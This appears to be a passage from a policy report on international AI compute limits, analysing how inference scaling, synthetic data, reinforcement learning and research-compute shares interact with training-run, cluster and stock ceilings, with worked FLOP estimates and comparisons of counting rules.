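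The developer must also identify the right answer among the wrong ones. Software can test a program or check a formal proof with little compute. For a medical or strategic question, the developer has to take the most common answer or use another model to choose, and either method can select a wrong answer.

Search applies the checking earlier, scoring partial solutions and continuing only the promising ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It reached a rating of 5,185 with search, while the same network without search was rated 3,055. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

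Teams of agents combine these methods. Several copies of a model work on parts of a task, try rival approaches or check each other's results. But more copies do not always replace one long effort. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared single long attempts with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks such as software engineering, where later steps build on earlier ones.

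The results also show how much it helps to check answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Even the lower figure overstates the practical gain, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was correct, and a real user would not know which one to believe.

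Developers have no rule for choosing among these methods that works in every case. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies on eight open models and four reasoning datasets, and no strategy was best across all of them.

### The curve of equal performance

Within limits, different mixtures of training and inference produce equally good results. If T is the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on one task, the mixtures lie roughly on a curve:

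T^e × I = constant

The exponent e determines how much more inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute. If e is 1, a tenfold cut in training compute requires ten times as much inference compute per task, and if e is 2, it requires a hundred times as much. The curve is roughly L-shaped because a weak model eventually gains nothing from more inference compute, and a model that uses very little compute per task gains less and less from more training.

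Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made the best-known early estimates in 2023, using evidence on five techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their figures as powers of ten. The table shows the figures for search and repeated attempts, converted to multiples.

| Technique | Largest cut in training compute | Matching increase in inference |
|---|---|---|
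| Tree search, as in game-playing programs | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to cut training compute by about a factor of ten in exchange for somewhat more than a tenfold increase in inference compute. When checking answers takes little compute, the trade can go much further, but at a poor rate, since e is 2 in the last row.

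Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested directly whether inference compute can substitute for training compute on competition mathematics. They further trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 to revise answers or to score individual steps, and sorted 500 problems into five levels of difficulty. Choosing the method to suit the difficulty matched the accuracy of simple repeated sampling while using as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

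They then compared this model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered only once. To make the comparison fair, they let the smaller model spend on inference whatever it had saved on training. For a model M times as large, its inference per answer could grow by:

M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R

R is the number of tokens the model processes during inference divided by the number it saw in pretraining. With M at 14, a lightly used model (R = 0.16) could use 258 times as much compute per answer, while a heavily used one (R = 22) could use only 16 times as much. Extra inference compute was usually the better choice for easy and medium problems or light use, while the larger model was usually better for hard problems or heavy use.

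A developer under a run ceiling is not allowed to train the larger model, so it might use extra inference even if that costs far more than the training would have. The more important result for such a developer is that extra inference brought very little benefit on the hardest problems.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In some later experiments, small models beat much larger ones. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion parameters used search and a scoring model to beat one with 405 billion on the same kind of competition mathematics. The best method depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem, so the result is weak evidence about work that is hard to score.

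Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate between training and inference compute from published test results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The study puts e at 1.4, meaning that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 25 times as many tokens. These two counts differ only by a factor of 14, however, which implies an e of about 1.2. The rate may be even more favorable to the smaller model when measured in operations instead of tokens. If it has a third as many parameters, each token takes a third of the compute, so 14 times the tokens take only about five times the operations.

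These figures come from models that different companies released at different times, and many of the training totals are outside estimates. Newer methods may therefore explain some of the apparent advantage of the larger runs. The study also leaves out repeated sampling with selection, the technique with the widest range in the 2023 estimates.

Where the gains flatten varies enormously by task. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow:

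| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. For the software test, the usual budget was already large. HealthBench is the clearest case of a plateau, since using 625 times as many tokens barely raised the score.

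Hacking tasks are at the other extreme. In one AISI study of simulated network attacks, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI observed no plateau. In another AISI study, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size required more compute than the last. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks that take humans about 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take humans about 14 hours.

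Not all of that sevenfold gain comes from substituting inference compute for training compute, because longer tasks also contain more work. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws this distinction. AISI finds that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. A model that runs out of budget halfway through a long task may already have been capable of finishing it. Substitution occurs when a model with less training uses more inference compute to reach the same result as a model with more training, and fewer studies measure that.

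Training also makes inference more productive. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually achieved more with large inference budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained five times as many points from the same proportional increase in tokens, though the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. A ceiling on training runs therefore also limits what a party can achieve with inference, especially on hard problems, but more inference can still raise a model's capability above what it shows in short answers.

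Developers can also design a model for heavy inference without exceeding the run ceiling. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to 106 models and found that developers who plan to sample a model many times should make it much smaller and train it on far more text. Under the standard case's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a 400-billion-parameter model on 42 trillion tokens or a 100-billion-parameter model on 167 trillion. The smaller model would produce four times as many samples for the same inference compute. Finding that much good text would be difficult. The best proportions at this scale are also uncertain, because all 106 models had fewer than a billion parameters.

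### Compute per task and compute for all tasks

The exchange rate describes one task. A party's total bill is:

total inference = number of tasks × compute per task

Suppose a model trained with 10^27 FLOP needs 10^18 operations for a task, as many as a 500-billion-parameter model uses to process a million tokens. The party in the standard case may train models with at most 10^26 FLOP. If e is between 1 and 2, its model needs 10 to 100 times as much inference to do the task equally well. The table shows what the party's million chips can deliver at each factor. The last row uses a factor of 10,000, which appears in one of Ord's examples.

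| Compute per task (FLOP) | Time on one chip | Tasks per day on the whole stock | Share of the stock for 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 17 minutes | 86 million | 0.01% |
| 10^19 (10 times as much) | 2.8 hours | 8.6 million | 0.1% |
| 10^20 (100 times as much) | 28 hours | 860,000 | 1.2% |
| 10^22 (10,000 times as much) | 116 days | 8,600 | 116% |

The absolute numbers are optimistic because chips often run below their training speed when they generate text, but this does not affect the ratios.

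A company whose customers request 50 million such tasks a day would use 58% of the stock in the first row. It would need almost six such stocks at ten times the compute per task, and 58 at a hundred times. A laboratory with 10,000 important tasks a day could use a hundred times the compute per task with only 1.2% of the chips. Ord makes the same point about the first days of a powerful new model. If the model reaches its level through a hundredfold increase in inference, its owner can apply it to only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that didn't need the increase.

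The substitution even reduces total compute if the party runs few enough tasks. Training with 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27 saves 9 × 10^26 FLOP. With ten times the inference compute, each task uses an extra 9 × 10^18 FLOP, so the party uses less compute in total until it has completed 100 million tasks. With a hundred times the inference compute, it uses less for the first 9 million tasks.

AI research is the most worrying task on which inference compute might replace training compute. A better training algorithm needs to be found only once, and every later run benefits from it, so a laboratory can justify using thousands of chip-hours on the search. Experiments can also check the ideas. Some checks, such as timing a faster piece of software, take little compute, which makes long searches practical. Testing a new training method may take a substantial training run, which puts it closer to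 the "expensive to check" row of the 2023 estimates, where extra inference compute can reduce training compute by at most a factor of ten.

The burden on mass service may not last, either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, objects that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the price of reaching a fixed score on one index falls by a median of 73-fold a year, with very wide variation. This figure measures price rather than operations, and part of the decline comes from newly trained models and better chips, which an agreement might restrict. But even if compute per task fell only tenfold a year, a hundredfold penalty would disappear in two years.

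### Which ceilings limit it

A ceiling on training runs does not limit inference. Because MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, they could run inference on models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

A cluster ceiling only partly limits the use of inference compute in place of training compute. Independent attempts at a problem exchange little more than a question and some answers, so a party can spread them over many sites without the communication problems of distributed training. Ord expects this to reduce the need for very large data centres and to make it harder for governments to follow AI development by watching those centres. The party in the standard case could use all 100 of its maximum-size clusters on one problem, unless the agreement counted clusters that share a job as one. Even a cluster of 16 chips, which MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could complete about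 14 of the hundredfold tasks a day if its chips achieved the standard case's speed.

A stock ceiling limits the total number of tasks. At 10^20 operations each, the party's million chips could complete at most about 320 million tasks a year. But a stock large enough for ordinary public services will always have room for a few thousand very compute-intensive tasks.

### Limiting inference directly

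Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* closes part of this gap by explicitly applying its ceiling on operations per second to running AI systems. It defines the "Inference Compute Rate" as the compute used to produce an output divided by the time since the previous one. The definition includes all the neural networks that contributed to an output, so a thousand cooperating agents would count as one system.

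A speed limit restricts how much computation a system can do per second, but not how long it can work. At Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s, a system could perform one of the hundredfold tasks in a second, and could spend 2.6 × 10^26 operations on a single problem in a month. A speed limit is therefore better suited to preventing very fast, very large AI systems than ones that work on a problem for a long time. *Keep the Future Human* also describes metering, in which a remote authority licenses a fixed amount of inference, measured in time, operations or tokens, and the chips stop when it runs out. Metering could limit total computation as well as speed, but it needs chips that enforce the licence.

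Ord suggests more modest measures because he is writing mainly about regulation, not prohibition. As an example of the danger, he describes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. That implies an exchange rate of about 1.3 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, sustained over a thousandfold difference in training. In the 2023 estimates, inference can make up for that large a difference only on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and at a worse rate. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the observed plateaus make such a leap less likely. Ord accepts that current techniques often reach plateaus, but notes that companies keep pushing them back. He would keep training thresholds, since the most capable systems will probably still need large training runs, and perhaps add a lower threshold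 for models trained to use a lot of inference. He also wants regulators to test models with large amounts of inference, because a model's short answers may not show what it can do.

Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement would need more invasive controls, covering inference, if dangerous models already existed when it took effect. They count AI that can automate much of AI development among these models. They also warn that an innovation that made much better use of inference could endanger the agreement with little warning.

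Such controls would be intrusive. An inspector enforcing a ceiling on training has to establish that chips are not being used for training, but one enforcing a limit on compute per task has to know which requests belong to the same task. An operator could disguise a thousand attempts at one problem as requests from a thousand ordinary customers, and detecting this might require access to the customers' questions. *Beyond Training* (2026), which sorts proposals for governing inference by technical readiness, argues that engineers have developed ways to verify inference without fitting them into a system of governance, while policy writers have proposed obligations without saying which mechanisms could enforce them.

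## Synthetic data and reinforcement learning as a way around the run ceiling

When a model reasons at length about a customer's question, it gives a better answer, but the model itself does not change. If the developer saves such answers and trains a later model on them, that model may reach the same quality with much less reasoning. A ceiling on training runs limits this training. The counting rule determines whether the ceiling also limits the inference that produced the answers, which can take more compute than the training run itself.

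### From outputs to parameters

In the simplest method, a developer has a model write many samples, discards the bad ones and trains a new model on the rest. If a model solves a problem in one of 20 attempts and a program can identify the correct one, the developer gets correct solutions from a model that is usually wrong.

Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, as the generator to transfer its abilities to a more efficient student. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the student can learn to match the teacher's predictions directly or train on text the teacher wrote. Training on text requires no access to the teacher's parameters, so a company can distil a rival's model through the rival's public service.

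In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts during training and learns from them after a program or another model scores them. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every update changes the model, so the developer must keep generating new attempts instead of reusing old ones.

### The cost of a training token

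The rules of two operations per parameter for generating a token and six for training on it give the cost of synthetic data relative to the run that uses it. If the developer generates k tokens for each one it keeps, and trains on each kept token once, then:

data cost ÷ training cost = (k × teacher's parameters) ÷ (3 × student's parameters)

Generating synthetic data takes a third as much compute as training the student on it if the teacher is the same size as the student and none of the data is filtered out. It takes 3.3 times as much compute as training if the teacher is ten times as large, and 6.7 times as much if the teacher is the same size but a filter keeps only one token in 20.

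Suppose the party in the standard case, whose runs may not exceed 10^26 FLOP, has a teacher model with a trillion parameters and wants to train a student with 400 billion.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher writes 100 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^12 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^26 |
| A program checks them and keeps 5 trillion | – | Negligible |
| The student trains on these and 25 trillion tokens of ordinary text | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) | 7.2 × 10^25 |
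| Total | | 2.7 × 10^26 |

The party reports a run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the ceiling, although generating the data took twice as much compute as the ceiling allows. Having a second model as large as the teacher read and score every sample would add another 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The cluster ceiling does not prevent this, because each cluster needs only its own copy of the teacher. Ten clusters of the maximum size could generate the data in 23 days at training speed, or 116 days if generation ran at a fifth of that speed. A cap on the bandwidth between sites would not prevent it either, because synthetic data is text, and a cap has to let text through for ordinary services. At 18 bits per token, the 5 trillion tokens take up about 11 terabytes, which a 5 Gbit/s link can carry in five hours.

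Devoting so many resources to data would not always be worthwhile. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities, cites a finding that using models larger than about 3 billion parameters to rephrase web text brings diminishing returns. It also cites the risk of "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose diversity. Reliable checks and real source documents reduce that risk, so the example is most realistic for mathematics and programming.

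### How much developers spend on generation

The most detailed public figures on reinforcement learning come from *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its open model family. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20 machines generated attempts and 8 updated the parameters, but those 8 spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The report estimates that generation used about 5 times as much compute as updating for this model and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter version. The machine counts and waiting time imply 10 times as much for the larger model, so the estimate of 5 may be too low.

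Generation takes a larger share when attempts are longer. It can use 70% of the computing resources when attempts run to 16,000 tokens, according to *SortedRL* (2026), and *History Rhymes* (2025) found that it took more than 95% of the time at 32,000 tokens or more. Grading can also take a significant share. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two Chinese models, attempts account for 43.8% of the larger model's reinforcement-learning cost, updates for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. In an extreme case, *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) generates and judges 1,024 answers for each problem, and updating the parameters took only about 10 of the 413 seconds in a typical training step.

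Most of these figures measure time or money, and a count of operations gives a different picture. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the total into attempts, updates and grading. Simplified, with P for the model's parameters and G for the grader's:

reinforcement-learning FLOP = 2 × P × tokens generated + 2 × G × tokens graded + 6 × P × tokens learned from

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that some methods also run an unchanged reference copy of the model, which adds another 2 × P operations per token. If the model learns from every attempt and a simple program grades them, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. It takes far more than a quarter of the time because memory bandwidth limits how fast chips generate text. For the same reason, inference chips counted at a discount would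 suit this work.

The difference could decide whether a run is legal. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the machines updating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens. Learning from those tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP and generating them another 1.2 × 10^21, which together fall below the 10^22 at which the draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval. But this stage of post-training, including a short round of learning from preferences, took about 97,000 chip-hours. An inspector who multiplied those by the standard case's speed would get 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times the draft's post-training limit. The lower figure leaves out any discarded attempts and the extra work of handling long texts, but these are unlikely to explain a seventyfold gap. Chip-hours are therefore a poor check on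 declared operations in reinforcement learning unless the inspector also measures utilisation.

Published costs for synthetic data are rarer, but the three projects below all spent heavily on it compared with training.

| Project | Data generation | Training it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 675 tonnes of CO2 | 647 tonnes for all final training runs |
| PleIAs's SYNTH corpus | 6,145 chip-hours | 843 chip-hours for one 600-million-parameter model |
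| RODS, which trains models to use software tools | 448 chip-hours | 448 chip-hours of reinforcement learning |

Morrison and colleagues use emissions to compare different makes of chip, so their figures indicate energy use, not operations. In *RODS* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote tasks for a model an eighth of its size, aiming for tasks that the smaller model solved only some of the time. Using about 800 of these tasks at a time worked as well as using a fixed set of 17,000. A developer can thus use more inference to reduce training, and a run ceiling encourages this.

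Frontier companies publish much less. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* lists synthetic data among the uses of compute outside final training runs, but notes that companies rarely disclose how they divide it. An earlier SemiAnalysis article described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. In January 2026, the firm's analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote that major gains were coming from increasing it. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning is uncertain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that it rose from about 20% of the total for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, but both models are tiny by current standards.

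### How much the student gains

In a controlled test, PleIAs trained three identical 600-million-parameter models, one on its synthetic corpus, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents from the web. The runs took 843, 941 and 1,015 chip-hours respectively. Even after PleIAs gave the other two models extra training in answering questions, the model trained on synthetic data led them by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. Under a ceiling that counted only training, this model would register as using the least compute, although it used about seven times as much as either of the others when generating its data is included.

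Part of that advantage came from stronger models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 133 million tokens of examples to train the smaller models that generated the corpus. The chip-hours do not include the compute used to write them. The advantage may also be smaller for large models, which can learn more from ordinary text.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines distillation into larger students by comparing DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, with students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, against 72.6% for a student with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for the same score several-fold on science questions and a hundredfold or more on one mathematics test. Epoch AI distrusts these results because they depend so much on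 the test, and guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

Distillation mostly spreads capability that already exists. *SERA* (2026), on training programming agents, argues that the teacher's performance largely limits the student's, and that frontier developers may need reinforcement learning to go further. If a run ceiling is meant to stop progress beyond today's best models, generating solutions and checking them reliably is therefore a bigger threat to it than distillation, because the checks can reward solutions that no existing model produces dependably. In MiMo-V2.6, reinforcement learning costing $2.6 million raised the larger model's score on a software engineering test from 58.4 to 72.6. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning can enable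 a model to do tasks it could not have done before with any amount of inference, although evidence on how the gains grow with compute is thin.

### Three ways to charge for data

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute used to generate private synthetic data toward the total for the model trained on it, even for samples the developer discards. This rule applies when a developer assesses whether a model reaches the "systemic risk" threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For smaller models, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

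The guidelines exclude failed experiments in data generation but count discarded samples, and the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, a developer could generate ten complete datasets, train a small trial model on each and keep the best dataset. The other nine could be classed as either discarded samples or failed experiments.

Writing a dataset in advance does not optimise any parameters, so it falls outside the MIRI draft's definition of a training run. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning probably fall inside, because the definition names reinforcement learning and self-play. A developer could avoid counting these attempts by generating a large batch as ordinary inference, filtering it, fine-tuning the model on the remainder and repeating. If the model learns from one token in 20, the full process takes 46 operations per parameter for each token learned from,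 of which fine-tuning accounts for 6. Counting only the fine-tuning would let the developer train on nearly eight times as many tokens under the same limit. Separating the steps would also make learning less efficient, because the model that generated each batch would become increasingly outdated as fine-tuning proceeded.

The draft could still restrict data generation through the list of approved techniques, because it counts data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. Inspectors could also refuse a run that relied on an enormous synthetic dataset, but they would see only the 5 trillion tokens the filter kept, not the 95 trillion it discarded.

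A stricter rule would charge every model for the data it trains on, wherever the data came from:

charged FLOP = this run + the cost of generating and grading its data, including discarded samples

The table applies the three rules to the earlier example. The Commission's guidelines do not specify how to divide the compute used to generate shared data, so the third row follows their general principle that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts.

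| Case | European Commission | MIRI draft | Full charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data, one model | 2.7 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| The developer publishes the data | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Ten similar models share the private data | 2.7 × 10^26 each | 7.2 × 10^25 each | 2.7 × 10^26 each |
| The teacher predates the agreement and took 10^27 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26, or 1.3 × 10^27 with the teacher's training |

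The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That is sensible for a reporting rule, but under a prohibition a developer could bring an illegal run within the ceiling by publishing its data first. The guidelines set no minimum time or audience for publication. Publishing would also give rivals the data, but that would only weakly deter a government that cares more about the model than about its lead. Counting all the compute used to generate public data would remove the incentive to publish, but this is impossible for the whole web because nobody knows how much compute was used to generate most of its machine-written text. Negotiators could instead count the compute for all data generated at declared sites after the agreement takes effect, whether or not anyone publishes it, and exempt the rest.

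**Reused data.** PleIAs divides the computing used to produce its corpus among the four models it trained on it, so the 600-million-parameter model is charged 1,536 chip-hours instead of 6,145. This is reasonable bookkeeping but would be a bad treaty rule, because a developer could lower a model's charge by training extra models on the same data. In the worked example, adding seven tiny models would divide the charge for the data by eight and reduce the main model's charge to 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Each model benefits from the data as much as if it were the only one, so each should be charged for all the computing used to produce the tokens it uses. A label on the dataset could state this amount per kept token. In the example it would be 4 × 10^13 FLOP, so a model that used only a trillion of the tokens would be charged 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Because this method counts the same computing again for each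 model, the charges for several models would add up to more than the chips had performed, and inspectors could not use the sum to check a party's total computing.

No rule in the table counts the compute used to train an existing teacher model, unless the full charge is extended to include it. That extension would prohibit any student of a model that had exceeded the ceiling, and perhaps any model trained on web pages containing such a model's text. Without the extension, developers could use distillation to get around MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, because a new model trained on the old one's outputs may use up to 10^24 FLOP. Treating the student as a continuation of its teacher would close that gap.

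Even then, a FLOP limit would miss the smallest distillation runs. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 used around 4 billion tokens of data. Generating that many tokens with R1 takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them for one pass takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 13 hours on 16 H100s at the standard case's speed. Both figures are less than a tenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold, whereas training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit low enough to cover such a student would also cover a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning, so an agreement meant to prevent this kind of distillation would have to restrict who can collect the teacher's outputs in bulk.

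## Limits on the share of compute used for AI research

A ceiling on training runs also does not restrict the small experiments developers use to work out how to train better models. Under the standard case's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could run a thousand experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. Each would use only 1% of the compute allowed for a single run, but together they would use ten times that limit, and any better algorithm they produced would improve every later run. In 2026 several researchers proposed limiting the share of its compute that a company may use to make AI more capable.

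### Experiments and final runs

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate how three developers divided their spending on compute for research and development (R&D). OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of the models it released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

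These estimates are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% when one family of models with an uncertain training cost is excluded. The estimates also measure spending, and experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Even so, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs.

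In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that delaying only the training runs creates a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods that no one is yet allowed to use at full scale. Other countries could steal these methods during the delay, and capabilities could jump when large runs resume.

### Log, classify, disclose, audit

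The most detailed proposal is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project. A company would first log everything its chips do, in chip-hours. Each entry would record the user, the type of chip and the time. Entries for research jobs would also include the code, the datasets and pointers to any further jobs that those jobs started. Entries for customer traffic would record whether the outputs are used in training.

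The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much compute sat idle. AI systems and human reviewers identify which workloads advance capabilities. Experiments on algorithms, data generation, data filtering and training all count as capability work.

The third step is to publish the split, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean want each disclosure to explain the method, estimate the error rate and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as non-capability work. The disclosures would first appear in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. Finally, an outside auditor checks the result.

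Their example shows one company before and after it shifts compute away from capability work.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, without training on the traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
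| Total capability compute (second and fourth rows) | 66% | 20% |

This accounting avoids several problems with run ceilings. A developer gains nothing by splitting a run into stages or generating synthetic data in advance, because all of it counts toward the same total. Nobody has to decide which model a failed experiment belongs to. Counting chip time also captures more of the resources used in reinforcement learning than counting operations does. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof prefers to count operations because he considers chip-hours easier to game.

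A limit on the share does not cap the size of any single training run. In the standard case, 15% of the party's million chips could perform 4.7 × 10^27 operations in a year, which is 47 times the run ceiling, and the party could use them all to train one model. felipecalerof therefore adds a run ceiling as a backstop, partly because a very large training run is harder to disguise as something else.

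### The one-year estimate

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That cap is somewhat stricter than the 20% in their example. The estimate depends heavily on how much research slows when it has less compute, which nobody has measured well.

A separate model gives a way to check the size of the effect. The economist Li Gan, whose paper is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), assumes that:

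pace of research = productivity of the current model × (research share × total compute)^ε

In the main scenario ε is 1/2, so halving the research share cuts the pace to 71%, not 50%. AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, while total compute doubles every six months. If a company changes its research share once, at the start, the time to the endpoint is:

months = 12 × log2(1 + 1.83 ÷ m), where m = √(new share ÷ old share)

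Halving the share gives 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Cutting it from 66% to 15% gives 27.3 months, a delay of 9.3 months, which is a little less than Larsen and Dean's one-year delay. This agreement is only weak support, because Gan takes the 18-month baseline from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumes the value of ε.

### A share of a growing stock

The delay is short for such a deep cut because the company's total compute keeps growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Computing power may not grow at the same rate as spending, but suppose the standard party has no stock ceiling and its million chips multiply fourfold a year. Before the cap, it used 660,000 chips for capability research. A 15% cap cuts this to 150,000, but the number rises to 600,000 after one year and 2.4 million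 after two. Research compute passes its old level after about 13 months, or 16 months if the stock grows threefold a year.

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute also rose in 2025 while its share of total compute spending fell. Gan cites estimates that R&D took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Epoch AI puts the company's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. R&D's half would be more than $8 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024.

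A company could comply without using fewer chips for research. If it bought enough chips for customers to bring its total to 4.4 million, its 660,000 research chips would be 15% of the total. Idle chips would also lower the research share, so a cap should apply to the compute a company uses rather than the compute it owns.

A stock ceiling closes this gap by limiting the total from which the research share is taken. With a ceiling of a million chips and a 15% cap, the company can use at most 150,000 chips for research. The table applies Gan's equation to four rules and treats the stock ceiling as a freeze at the starting level.

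| Rule | Months to the endpoint | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 | – |
| 15% cap, stock keeps growing | 27 | 9 |
| Stock frozen, research stays at 66% | 32 | 14 |
| Stock frozen and 15% cap | 66 | 48 |

Together, the two limits add four years of delay, far more than the sum of their separate delays. The figures depend on the invented scenario, but the effect is general, because the share cap makes a one-time cut to research compute and the freeze stops it from growing back. The freeze also depends on the cap, since a party under a stock ceiling alone could move its customers' chips to research. If it used everything except the idle 7% for research, the 14-month delay would shrink to about 9 months.

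Alternatively, felipecalerof proposes capping the absolute amount of R&D compute that a company may use in a year, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. This limit would not rise as the stock of chips grew, but a company could split into several legal entities and claim an allowance for each. It would also restrict only the leading companies, while smaller rivals caught up. Under a share cap, a laboratory could instead merge with a large cloud company to increase its total compute, and therefore the amount it could use for research.

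### What counts as capability research?

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they concede that a precise definition is hard to give. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, say a definition has to slow progress substantially even when companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they would ignore activities that use little compute. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything a company does, because companies should be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and because serving outsiders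 spreads power and information about what models can do. If the boundaries prove too hard to judge, they would drop the exceptions for safety work and product development.

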